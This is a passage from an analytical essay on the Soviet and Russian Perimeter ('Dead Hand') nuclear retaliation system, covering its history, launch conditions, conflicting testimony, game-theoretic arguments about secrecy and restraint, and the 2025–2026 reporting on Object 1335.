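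The Defence Ministry ordered work on the command missile in 1974, too early for the Pershings to have been the original reason for Perimeter. The Yuzhnoye design bureau in Ukraine adapted an existing intercontinental missile, the MR UR-100, and a design bureau at the Leningrad Polytechnic Institute built the radio equipment that replaced its warheads. Flight tests began in 1979.

### The rehearsal of November 1984

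On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what seemed to be a routine test. Nine years later, the newspaper article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) revealed that the Soviet military had been rehearsing retaliation without its leaders. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had corroborated key details.

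The exercise began in a simulated war room in Leningrad. From there, the General Staff sent a message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the code that unlocks the missiles, and it enabled the station to issue a launch order by itself. The station then sent an order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket took off, came within radio range of SS-18 nuclear missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space to one of them. That missile left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

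The Soviet military now knew that one missile in flight could launch another. It could not test the rest of the system under real conditions, with Moscow destroyed and nuclear explosions disrupting the radio signals. Nobody could have fully tested Kahn's imaginary machine either.

Blair says the rocket that carried the order was an SS-20, a mobile medium-range missile, while Military Review's *System "Perimeter"* says it was the 15A11, the silo-based command missile that Yuzhnoye had developed. Blair's version has better sources, but the sequence of events is the same in both.

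Perimeter entered service in January 1985. Leonid Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) gives the date as 1986, citing the Russian Defence Ministry's website. Test flights continued until then, which may explain the difference.

### From the alarm to the crew

The early-warning system raises an alarm and indicates the size of the apparent attack, from "a single target" to "a massive launch". Officers at the General Staff's command centre check the report. If it seems genuine, the duty officer sets up a conference call that is thought to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each has a Cheget terminal, better known as the nuclear briefcase. Ryabikhin says that permission to use nuclear weapons requires a code from at least two of the three terminals.

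If they agree, they send the preliminary command. In peacetime, the command system is physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command connects the system's links so that it can carry one out. The preliminary command does not launch anything, so Podvig thinks the leaders would not need to be certain of an attack before sending it. In a crisis, they might send it before any alarm.

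A mistake at this stage does not have to lead to a launch. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) retells a case from *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003) by Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build Perimeter. The command centre of the Rocket Forces once sent a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, but the others recognised the error.

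The preliminary command also permits at least one reserve command post to issue a launch order later, if certain conditions hold. The leaders commit themselves by giving this command. Unlike the commitments that Schelling described, this commitment leaves them free to decide against retaliating as long as they are alive and in contact. They give up control over what happens after their deaths, and an attacker can no longer count on preventing retaliation by killing them.

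The General Staff then waits for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on the country's territory. Leaders who survive the first explosions decide whether to retaliate. They might choose not to respond to a single missile, or even a single explosion, if they thought it was an accident. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in the book Podvig edited in 2001, lists three conditions that must all be met before a reserve command post may act without the leaders.

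| Condition | How the system establishes it | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The leaders give it in advance, probably along with the preliminary command | Launching after an accident in peacetime |
| Lost contact | Equipment confirms that communications with the leadership have failed | Launching while the leaders can still decide |
| Nuclear explosions | Sensors detect their effects on national territory | Launching because of a faulty radar or satellite report |

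Accounts of the sensors differ slightly. Korobushin mentioned light, radioactivity and air pressure; Surikov mentioned seismic shock, light and radiation; and Thompson listed seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors. Combining them helps rule out false alarms, because an earthquake shakes the ground without producing a flash or fallout, and a reactor accident can release radiation without a nuclear blast. When the American interviewer asked about earthquakes, Korobushin replied that the system is off except in a crisis.

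Requiring several conditions protects best against a false trigger when the conditions fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose that, once the leaders have given their authorisation in a crisis, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensors falsely detect an explosion and a 1 in 100 chance that contact with the leadership fails for a harmless reason. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. But one stray missile that hit Moscow could meet both conditions at once. Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single accidental explosion. If that explosion killed them, the crew of a reserve command post would have to decide whether to retaliate with much less information.

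If no explosion occurs, Perimeter returns to rest. Yarynich told Thompson that leaders who saw an ambiguous radar signal could turn the system on and wait. If the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, Perimeter would stand down, and the leaders would not have had to decide within minutes whether to launch.

According to Thompson, if the sensors detect an explosion but the lines to the General Staff still work, the system waits, probably for 15 minutes to an hour, and shuts down if there are no further signs of attack. The designers reasoned that officials would still be alive and could order retaliation themselves. An American land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so with a 15-minute wait, missiles launched just after the first explosion could kill the leaders after Perimeter had shut down. An hour's wait would avoid this, but it would also leave the system armed for longer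 after a false alarm.

If the sensors have detected explosions and the lines are dead, authority passes to the crew. Hoffman describes three or four officers in a buried globe who work through a checklist of the three conditions. Thompson suggests that the person in charge could be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer. Yarynich wrote that no launch order could be prepared without the crew, and he stressed to Thompson that they "can" launch, meaning they do not have to. On this account, Perimeter is semi-automatic. Podvig cautions that it is unknown how much freedom the crew would have.

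### From the crew to the missiles

If the crew decide to launch, their order goes to the command missiles. Blair says it travels by low-frequency radio from a buried antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away, where the missiles record the instructions and launch themselves. Korobushin said the command missiles' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with a little over 100 for the silos of nuclear missiles. The extra protection makes sense because the country could lose most of its nuclear missiles and still retaliate, but Perimeter works only if at least one command missile survives.

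The command missiles broadcast the launch order and its authorisation codes during their flight. Blair puts the flight at 30 minutes, while according to the 2001 chapter the missiles transmit for 20 to 50 minutes. Yarynich says the order takes 35 to 40 minutes to reach the farthest missiles. These figures are compatible if Yarynich counted from the crew's decision and Blair from take-off.

By any of these figures, Perimeter is far slower than the normal command network, which takes 13 seconds. A missile that gets its order 40 minutes late has to survive the warheads that land in the meantime. Perimeter suits a country that plans to absorb an attack before retaliating, but it is a poor way to launch missiles before enemy warheads arrive.

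Missiles in silos can launch as soon as they receive the signal, without any action by their crews. Later versions of Perimeter can also send the order to mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. Submarines are the hardest to reach, because ordinary radio signals barely penetrate seawater. Relay stations have to receive the order and pass it on to submerged boats, and these stations may not survive the attack.

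The resulting strike could be much smaller than the thousands of warheads Blair wrote of, because its size would depend on how many missiles survived and received the signal. Podvig cites a Soviet document suggesting that the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack. The military calculated that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

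A small strike may be enough to deter an attack. In the attack game, retaliation leaves the attacker at −100. Suppose the surviving missiles could only bring it down to −20. Attacking would then be worth

10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 10 − 30p

and the chance of retaliation would have to exceed 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 11. Without a system like Perimeter, an attacker might hope to keep the chance below 1 in 3 by killing the leaders. With it, the attacker would also have to stop the order from getting through.

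Other parts of the command system also stand in the way of that plan. Podvig describes Perimeter as one of many communication systems that can deliver the order, alongside several reserve command posts, some of them in aircraft. He and some other writers call this whole arrangement Dead Hand. Even if an attacker destroyed every command missile, the order could still go out by other routes. Much of what people say about Perimeter, including the three conditions, is therefore really about the wider command system.

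### What the accounts rest on

Russian officials have confirmed very little about Perimeter. In 2011 the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, General Sergei Karakayev, told a Russian newspaper that the system existed and was on combat duty. The Defence Ministry's website calls it an automated complex for managing a massive retaliatory strike. Ryabikhin reports both statements. Several of the people who described the system had worked on it, so Ryabikhin's claim that everything else derives from rumours, mostly in Western media, is too dismissive.

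In September 2026, the Dossier Center, an investigative outlet, published a chronology of the military unit that runs a reserve command post at Kosvinsky Kamen, in the Urals. Other outlets reported that Russia had reactivated Dead Hand. Podvig replied that the system had never been out of service, and the chronology supports him.

The evidence for how an order moves through the system, though, is mostly testimony, and the published accounts are less independent than they look. A note to the 2001 chapter says that there is "almost no information about the Russian command and control system" and credits the description to work by Blair and Yarynich and to one magazine article. Podvig's 2025 paper cites Yarynich's book and the 2001 volume for the three conditions. Thompson got much of his account from Yarynich. These writers may agree about the conditions because they are repeating what the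 same few people said.

Blair and Yarynich disagree about what the crew do, which is the most important point. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team in the bunker had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". In his account, the crew only operate the equipment, which itself detects the explosions and the loss of contact and then forms the launch order. Yarynich wrote that the equipment could not do this without the crew, who in his account can refuse. Yarynich had worked on the system, which makes his account more credible, but he was also proud of it and had some reason to present it as safe. By 2007, Blair too was calling the system semi-automatic.

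The interviews by Hines and colleagues are more contradictory. Korobushin said in December 1992 that sensors would trigger the command rockets and that "there was no need for anyone to push a button". Nine months later, Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed such a trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said that the military had explored automatic triggers but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But Burr and Savranskaya note that several interviewees said the automatic trigger had been deployed, for use only in a crisis.

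The accounts may conflict partly because the interviewers wrote up both conversations from notes and, as they warn, some Soviet witnesses were uncomfortable with tape recorders and with the questions. Korobushin may have meant that nobody at the missile silos would have to push a button, which agrees with the other accounts. Or he may have been describing the design he had advised Akhromeev to reject. Most of the testimony fits the explanation that the Soviet Union deployed the command missiles and the sensors but left a person between them. Podvig also knows of a Soviet document indicating that the military did not run the system fully automatically in the 1980s.

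The evidence about Perimeter's present equipment is much weaker. Ryabikhin cites "unconfirmed information" that its central component is artificial intelligence software, which monitors many parameters through its own sensors. In other accounts, it monitors military radio traffic or checks whether people in the command posts are still alive. None of the named witnesses who worked on the Soviet system describes anything like this. A seismometer, a radiation detector and a check for a dead telephone line would be enough to test the three conditions.

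## Why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret

When Perimeter entered service in January 1985, the Soviet military hid it even from Soviet diplomats. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator while the military was creating the system, told Thompson that nobody had ever told him about it. George Shultz, the US secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, said he had never heard of it either. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, learned of it from Thompson in 2009 and replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

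Keeping Perimeter secret looks like the blunder that Dr. Strangelove complains about, since the Soviet Union seems to have accepted the risk of a false trigger without gaining any deterrence.

But secrecy may have hurt the Soviet Union less than this suggests, because American planners could fear retaliation without having heard of Perimeter. In the attack game, a chance of retaliation above 1 in 11 is enough to deter. If the planners already thought there was a 30 per cent chance that some surviving commander would get an order out, an attack was worth −23 points to them, and raising the chance to 90 per cent would not have changed their decision. They knew something about the Soviet command system. Stephen Meyer, an expert on the Russian military who had advised the CIA, told reporters in 1993 that "lots of the pieces" had been known for some time and that only the link between them was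 missing (Roanoke Times 1993, from a New York Times story).

Announcing Perimeter would have mattered most to an attacker who was nearly certain that killing the Soviet leaders would prevent any retaliation. Those leaders had begun to fear such an attacker by the late 1970s, so it remains unclear why they kept the system secret.

### Habit and the fear of sabotage

The simplest explanation is that the Soviet military kept almost everything secret. Its silence towards Kvitsinsky fits this, but would also fit a deliberate plan to stop the Americans from learning about the system through the negotiators. How officials behaved after the secret was out is better evidence. When Thompson raised the system in Moscow with Vladimir Dvorkin, a former official of the Strategic Rocket Forces, in February 2009, the interview ended almost at once. Blair had described the system in a newspaper more than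 fifteen years earlier, so refusing to discuss it kept little secret, and Dvorkin's reaction looks like habit. Gennady Khromov, whose notes explain the Soviet terms for different kinds of strike, was more helpful, but Podvig recalls on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that Khromov would not answer every question.

Thompson doubts that a habit of secrecy can fully explain such a large strategic error. The habit could at least be challenged, since a 1985 Soviet proposal would have involved informing the adversary.

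In an interview carried in 2009 by KPBS, a public broadcaster in San Diego, Thompson also said the Soviets feared that the Americans might find a way to disable, trick or destroy the system. If he is right that a working line to the General Staff can make it shut down, an attacker who knew this might try to trick it by killing the leaders while leaving a line open.

This is a good reason to hide how the system works, but a poor reason to hide that it exists. Suppose American planners who have never heard of Perimeter think the chance of retaliation after a decapitation strike is 5 per cent, while the real chance is 90 per cent. They expect to gain 4.5 points by attacking, so they attack. Now suppose the Soviet Union announces the system, and the Americans find countermeasures that cut the real chance to 50 per cent. They now expect to lose 45 points by attacking, so they hold back. The announcement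 would protect the Soviet Union even though it nearly halved the system's reliability. Secrecy would be better only if the countermeasures pushed the chance of retaliation below about 9 per cent, and the Soviet Union could make that harder by announcing only that the system existed.

### A system to restrain its own leaders

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the Soviet Union had built Perimeter mainly to restrain its own leaders. Leaders who were sure someone would retaliate after their deaths would not have to launch at the first doubtful warning. Zheleznyakov said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", and Yarynich said it was to avoid a tragic mistake.

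A short calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the leaders receive a warning of attack, and let

- p be the chance that the warning is real;
- s be the chance that retaliation still happens if they wait and the attack is real;
- V be the value they place on retaliating against a real attack;
- W be the cost of launching at a false alarm.

If they launch at once, they gain V when the warning is real and lose W when it is false. On average, this is worth pV − (1 − p)W. If they wait, a false alarm costs them nothing and a real attack brings retaliation with probability s, so waiting is worth psV. Launching early is better only if

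p > W / (W + V(1 − s))

If the leaders value retaliating as much as they fear launching by mistake, V equals W. With a fragile command system that gives them a 20 per cent chance of retaliating after waiting, they should launch if they are more than 56 per cent sure that the attack is real. With a system that raises the chance to 90 per cent, they should wait unless they are more than 91 per cent sure.

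The effect depends heavily on how much the leaders want to retaliate.

| Leaders' priorities | Threshold when s = 0.2 | Threshold when s = 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|
| V is five times W | 20% | 67% |
| V equals W | 56% | 91% |
| W is ten times V | 93% | 99% |

Suppose a real attack and a false alarm are equally likely in one week of a crisis, and the sensors never miss an attack. A warning then has a 50 per cent chance of being real. The leaders in the second and third rows would wait with or without Perimeter. Those in the first row would launch with the fragile system and wait with the reliable one. Zheleznyakov's word "hotheads" is apt because such a system makes the most difference to leaders who badly want revenge. Leaders who cared only about saving their own people would not need it, because they would never launch early. In the attack game, the survivors lose 10 points if they retaliate,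 which makes V negative for these leaders.

The formula treats late retaliation as equal to early retaliation, which favours Perimeter because an attack may destroy missiles before they are launched. Suppose the leaders valued retaliation in proportion to the number of missiles launched, and only 15 per cent of the force survived, the survival rate that the Soviet military expected for its mobile launchers. If V equals W, a reliable system would then raise the threshold only from about 51 to 54 per cent. Perimeter can make leaders patient only if they think a small retaliation is nearly as good as a large one. They may have thought so, since the military still counted on destroying 80 American targets.

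Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders, and so restrain them, even if the United States did not know about it. This explains why publicity was unnecessary, but not why the Soviet Union would avoid it. An announcement might even have helped to restrain Soviet leaders, because if it made an American attack less likely, a larger share of warnings would be false and the leaders would have more reason to wait. The claim about restraint explains the secrecy reasonably well only when combined with habit or the fear of sabotage. If the system's main purpose was to reassure a few people in Moscow, even a small risk of sabotage was reason enough to tell nobody else.

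### How good the evidence for restraint is

There is very little evidence that restraint was the original purpose. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov spoke in 2009, 35 years after the Defence Ministry ordered the system, and Thompson quotes no document from the period that gives restraint as the aim. Yarynich's account also calls for caution because he was proud of the system, and it is easier to be proud of a machine that prevents mistakes than of one that retaliates.

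Guy Raz, the host of the KPBS interview, found the explanation odd. The United States had openly presented the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space, as a deterrent, and Raz would have expected the Soviets to do the same with Perimeter. Thompson answered that the Soviets thought very differently about deterrence. The comparison is also not very strong, because Reagan had to argue for his plan in public to get Congress to pay for it, whereas the Soviet military did not need public support.

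Soviet strategy is a more serious problem for the explanation. Podvig says that Soviet leaders had planned since the early 1970s to absorb an attack before retaliating. If so, they had less need to be restrained from launching on warning. General Korobushin describes a plan to launch on warning, which fits the explanation better, but Podvig's account has stronger support.

It seems more likely that the military built Perimeter to get launch orders through after an attack, which any strategy of absorbing a first strike requires. Podvig calls a command system that can survive an attack a normal and even essential part of running a nuclear force. Such a system would make waiting easier even if nobody had designed it to restrain hotheads, and people who had worked on it could sincerely remember this benefit as its purpose. Thompson's view that Perimeter made the world safer overall depends on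 whether it had this effect, not on whether anyone intended it.

### What the Americans could not be reassured about

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described a danger he called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". An armed homeowner goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the homeowner may shoot because the burglar looks frightened enough to shoot, and the burglar may be frightened because the homeowner looks the same way. As each person responds to the other's fear, a small temptation to strike first can grow.

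Nuclear powers can frighten each other in the same way. If Soviet leaders fear losing their ability to retaliate, they are tempted to launch on a doubtful warning. If American leaders realise this, they have a reason to strike first in a crisis. Soviet leaders who understand that reason then have more reason to believe the next warning.

Perimeter could make Soviet leaders less tempted to launch in panic, but keeping it secret reduced the benefit because the Americans did not know that Soviet leaders could wait. Suppose the Americans think there is a 10 per cent chance that Soviet leaders will launch in panic during a crisis, and Perimeter cuts the real chance to 2 per cent. The Americans will still plan for 10 per cent, and they may be nervous enough to strike first. Soviet leaders know this, so they still have to take every warning seriously.

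Perimeter may also make its owner bolder, because a government that is certain of retaliating may expect its opponents to back down. Suppose Perimeter halves the chance that a crisis ends in a mistaken launch, from 2 to 1 per cent, but its owner gets into three times as many crises. The overall risk of a mistaken launch then rises by half.

A retaliation system should do little to embolden leaders while it is secret. Certain retaliation does not save their lives or their cities, so it should embolden them only if they expect the adversary to fear it, and an adversary cannot fear a system it has never heard of. The Soviet Union also had thousands of other warheads to embolden it, so Perimeter probably added little. This argument is weaker once the system is public, because leaders can then use it to frighten people.

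### How the secret came out

Blair's October 1993 article was the first major disclosure of Perimeter in the West. He wanted both countries to take their missiles off high alert, and presented the system as an example of the danger of keeping them on alert. Some American intelligence officials said the available evidence did not support the report. According to the Roanoke Times, Robert Gates, who had directed the CIA until that January, said, "My instinctive reaction is that they wouldn't do that," but warned against ruling it out. Meyer found the report credible and described Blair as very cautious about evidence.

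Yarynich also began writing about the system in 1993 and published his book on nuclear command ten years later. The book was apparently hard to find. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California borrowed a copy from Blair, scanned it and put the whole text online in 2015, three years after Yarynich's death (Dill 2015, *C3*).

Yarynich gave Thompson two reasons to be open about Perimeter. He thought countries are safer when they understand how others control their nuclear weapons, and the reciprocal fear of attack supports this view. He also thought Perimeter could deter future enemies if they knew about it. After the heated exchanges between Washington and Moscow over Georgia, he expected more crises and called it "nonsense not to talk about Perimeter". Yet when he met Thompson in a Washington restaurant, he kept looking over his shoulder and worried that his openness was putting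 him in danger.

By 2009, sixteen years of publications about Perimeter had drawn little attention. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) called Thompson's article "a public unveiling" of an "alleged" system and described it as bewildering that hardly anyone knew of the system. If arms control specialists were surprised in 2009, Blair's article can hardly have changed what governments did. Blair complained to Thompson that both countries were still acting as they had in the Cold War. But this is a poor test of Yarynich's case for openness, because an adversary can't respond to a disclosure it hasn't noticed, and is more likely to believe one from the government concerned.

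General Karakayev gave the first official confirmation of Perimeter in a 2011 newspaper interview. In Nosovsky's (2017) translation, he said that the order for a retaliatory strike "may come from the system, not people". He seems to be claiming that Perimeter is fully automatic, but he may only have meant that a command missile can deliver an order to launchers whose crews have lost contact with headquarters. A government that wants to deter attackers might not mind the ambiguity. President Vladimir Putin also spoke publicly about the wider command system, urging officials to keep upgrading it however modern it already was (The Moscow Times, 2020).

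### Medvedev, Trump and the submarines

On 31 July 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, brought up Dead Hand in a public quarrel with President Donald Trump, who had told Russia to end its invasion of Ukraine by 8 August or face tougher sanctions (Meduza, 2025). Medvedev wrote on Telegram that Trump should remember his favourite films about "The Walking Dead" and how dangerous the "non-existent in nature 'Dead Hand'" could be, in the translation printed by The Blaze. He also mocked Trump for reacting so nervously to a few words from a former president, according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025).

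The next day, Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines "to be positioned in the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. The White House did not say where the submarines would go. Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, found it unclear what the order involved but considered it a surprisingly strong signal, useful for deterring Russian nuclear threats.

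Medvedev's post is a poor example of how Perimeter is supposed to deter, because Trump was threatening sanctions and nobody had reason to think sanctions would trigger the system. The post fits the worry that a known retaliation system may embolden its owner, although Medvedev had made many nuclear threats without mentioning Perimeter. Space War reports that critics dismiss his posts as attempts to stay relevant among the Russian elite.

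If the exchange changed anyone's behaviour, it may have been Russia's. *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row* (Shelton, 2025) reported that on 4 August the Kremlin played down the submarine order and called for restraint in nuclear rhetoric. Charter 97's *Trump Shocked The Kremlin With His Decision To Send Nuclear Subs* (2025), citing The Moscow Times, noted that Medvedev had not posted on Telegram since 31 July, though his silence may have had another cause. Trump said he was responding to Medvedev's statements, which is different from being deterred by the system they referred to.

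### Russian state media in 2026

Perimeter was in the news again in September 2026, when journalists reported on Object 1335, the reserve command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on more than two million Russian procurement documents, which showed large purchases of building materials for the site between 2018 and 2024. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) cites earlier accounts by two Russian officers. V. G. Khalin, a retired major general, wrote in 2022 about work to put Perimeter's automation system on trial duty at the site, and a colonel wrote in 2025 that it had entered full service in 2023.

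Russian state media used the foreign reports to advertise the system. Esina (2026) wrote in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that Perimeter does its job because nobody even contemplates a nuclear attack on Russia. The article, *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"* ("Russia has modernised the Perimeter nuclear retaliation system"), also repeats the unconfirmed claim that artificial intelligence runs the system.

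A day later, the state broadcaster's news site Vesti published *Эксперт Ходаренок объяснил, в чем предназначение российской системы "Периметр"* ("The expert Khodarenok explained the purpose of Russia's Perimeter system") (Tyulyubaeva, 2026), which quotes Colonel Mikhail Khodarenok, a military commentator. He says that an enemy may hope to paralyse the Russian leadership and escape retaliation, but that this will never happen, because Perimeter will cause the enemy unacceptable damage in any case. Strangelove thought the Soviets should have sent this message, and Yarynich recommended something similar in 2009.

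The absence of attacks is weak evidence for Esina's claim that Perimeter works. The United States also did not attack before the system entered service in January 1985, or between then and October 1993, when American leaders apparently knew nothing about it. The many other Soviet and Russian weapons that could survive an attack may be enough to explain why none came. Publicity about Perimeter could still matter if an American president considered a strike on the Russian leadership in a future crisis, but nothing that has happened so far shows that it would.

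Danwatch says that Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access to the procurement database, and that its journalists got around this with computer scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The documents mention at least 24 underground chambers, and the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart, according to The Insider. An attacker planning to disable the command post would want to know these details.

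## The proposal to remove the officer from the decision

Soviet engineers planned at least one version of Perimeter that could launch without an officer's decision. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes an original plan in which leaders could activate the system's command post at the first signs of an attack. If no order to stop arrived within a certain time, the command missiles would take off and broadcast the launch order. The launch would therefore go ahead if the attack killed the leaders, but they could cancel it if they learned that the warning was false.

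This design treats silence as a sign that the leaders are dead, but a broken cable also causes silence. Suppose leaders activate the system ten times because of doubtful warnings, and each stop order has a 99 per cent chance of getting through. There is then almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one order fails and the missiles launch at a country that has done nothing. The people who decided to deploy Perimeter considered the chance that nobody could stop the sequence and dropped the automatic launch. In the deployed system, lost contact is only one of the three conditions for launching without the leaders.

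Yarynich also says that the Soviet Union rejected automatic designs before Perimeter entered service in January 1985. Surikov remembered Marshal Akhromeev turning one down. But the idea still had at least one senior supporter in 1985.

### Belyakov's complaint

Oleg Belyakov headed the Military Industry Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee. In a 1985 internal document on making the strategic forces more effective, he complained that officials had paid too little attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". The top command would activate it in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig published the passage in 2006 on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces and commented that this was exactly a Doomsday Machine.

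The notification makes this a commitment of the kind Kahn and Schelling discussed. The Soviet Union would have told the Americans, before they could attack, that killing its leaders would no longer prevent retaliation. The Americans would then have had the last clear chance to avoid the disaster. The secret system the Soviet Union actually built could not influence them in this way.

Belyakov's proposal was still milder than Kahn's machine. It would have used the existing missiles, so it was closer to Kahn's Homicide Pact, in which each country destroys only the other. It would also have been off most of the time. Presumably the leaders could have switched it off again while they were alive and in contact, so they would have committed themselves only to what happened after their deaths.

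Switching the system on only in a crisis makes sense under the break-even formula for false triggers, 0.9a − b. Suppose the chance of an attack during a month-long crisis is 5 per cent, and the announced system cuts it to 1 per cent. The owner gains as long as the chance of a false trigger that month is below 3.5 per cent. In a quiet month, when the chance of an attack is perhaps 0.01 per cent, the chance of a false trigger would have to be below 0.009 per cent even if the system prevented every attack. However, a crisis also makes false triggers more likely. Conventional bombing might cut the lines to Moscow, and a nuclear accident is more plausible when crews are moving weapons.

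It is unclear whether the Americans would have believed the notification. Podvig notes that the United States was very sceptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. But the Americans doubted that promise because they suspected Soviet intentions, and the same suspicion might have made them readier to believe a threat. They also didn't have to be sure. In the attack game, a 1 in 11 chance that the announcement is true is enough to deter an attacker who would otherwise expect no retaliation.

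The notification might also have frightened the Americans into attacking. Podvig presumes that Soviet leaders would have activated the automatic mode by issuing the preliminary command at the start of the crisis, instead of waiting for a missile warning. The Americans, already fearing a surprise attack, would then have learned that Soviet forces were ready to carry out a launch order. Activating a purely retaliatory system could have looked to them much like preparing for a first strike.

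It is unclear why Belyakov's colleagues did not take up the idea. According to Podvig, Soviet documents show that it lacked support among the leadership and that the command system never operated in this mode.

### Object 1335

The Sunday Times, the Dossier Center and the Danish outlet Danwatch raised the question of the automatic mode again in September 2026, when they published a joint investigation of Object 1335, the command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen.

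The Soviet Union had chosen the mountain for its rock. The Dossier Center found a poster with a chronology, which Podvig published in translation. It begins with proposals from 1975 to 1980 for a command post with "absolute" protection. The post's radio antennas would be deep underground, so the designers needed rock that radio waves could pass through. Measurements in 1981 confirmed that this mountain was unusually suitable, and construction began in 1982 under the code name Grot. The post was meant to be a backup for the central command post of the Strategic Rocket Forces.

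The new reporting covered what the Russian military bought for the site between 2018 and 2024. Danwatch counted thousands of orders, including enough cement for a 30- to 40-storey building and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. According to The Insider, the investigators estimated the steel at about 20,000 tonnes, enough for roughly three Eiffel Towers. Purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021. In 2020, contractors used 361 kilometres of cable, 5,429 light fittings, 30 transformers and 160 ventilation units. Other orders were for earthquake-resistant air conditioning and filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination.

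These records are good evidence that Russia enlarged a bunker and expects people to live in it during a nuclear war. If anything, the lights and air filters suggest that the military still wants a crew there. But the bunker's construction cannot show whether the crew has to approve a launch. The evidence on that comes from a retired general's writings.

### Khalin's two modes

Major General Viktor Khalin helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. He writes about it fairly openly in *Veteran Missileman*, a military newspaper. In one article he wrote that the upgraded system can retaliate "both in automated and in automatic mode", in Podvig's translation. The Insider reports that he wrote in 2026 that Object 1335 had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

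The Russian words for "automated" and "automatic" are as similar as the English ones, but the exiled Kremlin critic Khodorkovsky (2026) explains in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* that only the automated mode leaves the final decision to a person. So Khalin's "automated" means semi-automatic, and his "automatic" means fully automatic.

Podvig maintains that nobody ever switched the system off. He also says the automatic mode is not entirely new, because the capability existed in the 1980s. This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2006. In his post about Belyakov on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, he said the Soviet Union never built the automatic machine, and he told a reader that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response.

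The conflict is partly about names, since in 2006 Podvig was describing Perimeter narrowly, as the missiles that relay an order, and in 2026 he was discussing the reserve command post that gives it. A system may also have a capability that its owner never uses. But neither point fully explains how the capability could have existed in the 1980s if the Soviet Union never built the automatic machine, or why Belyakov would have complained in 1985 that a proposal to create one was being neglected.

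Podvig may use "capability" to mean only that the system could be made automatic. He writes that the procedure makes automatic operation possible "in principle", since after the preliminary command the system needs only confirmation of an attack. Equipment that already detects explosions and lost contact might need only minor rewiring to launch by itself. If so, the Soviet Union had the parts of an automatic system but never connected them, and both of Podvig's statements are roughly true. Khalin seems to be describing a working automatic mode that Russian leaders can select.

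Khalin worked on the control equipment, so he should know what it can do. But he also has reasons to make it sound impressive, because he helped develop it and was an officer in a force meant to deter attackers. No published document confirms his claim. Even if it is true, the leaders may never have selected the automatic mode and may not intend to. An article in a veterans' newspaper is also a poor substitute for Belyakov's notification, because an adversary who reads it learns that Russia could remove the officer from the decision, but not whether it has.

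### What the officer contributes

Podvig thinks the choice of mode makes little difference at a reserve command post. In one mode, an officer deep inside a mountain sees a red light on a panel and turns a key; in the other, the signal from the light goes straight to the key's circuit. If the order is supposed to go out when certain conditions are met, he asks, "does it really matter how the key is turned?"

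Removing the officer from the decision matters if officers sometimes refuse orders. The best Soviet evidence that one might is the mistaken preliminary command that Yarynich described, which Khodorkovsky dates to the 1970s. The command came from the proper headquarters through the proper channel, so a machine that checked only the source and channel would have obeyed it. But only one missile division obeyed, and Khodorkovsky writes that most commanders suspected something was wrong.

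The same independence would have hindered the Soviet Union in a real war, when it would have needed every division to respond to a preliminary command at once. The commanders were also deciding only whether to prepare their missiles. Someone who ignores an order to prepare can still obey later if it turns out to be genuine, so there is fairly little risk in being sceptical.

Stanislav Petrov's decision is more famous. On the night of 26 September 1983, the computer processing data from the Soviet early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warnings. Petrov doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, knew that the satellite system was new and saw no confirmation from radar. He told the command centre above him that the alarm was false.

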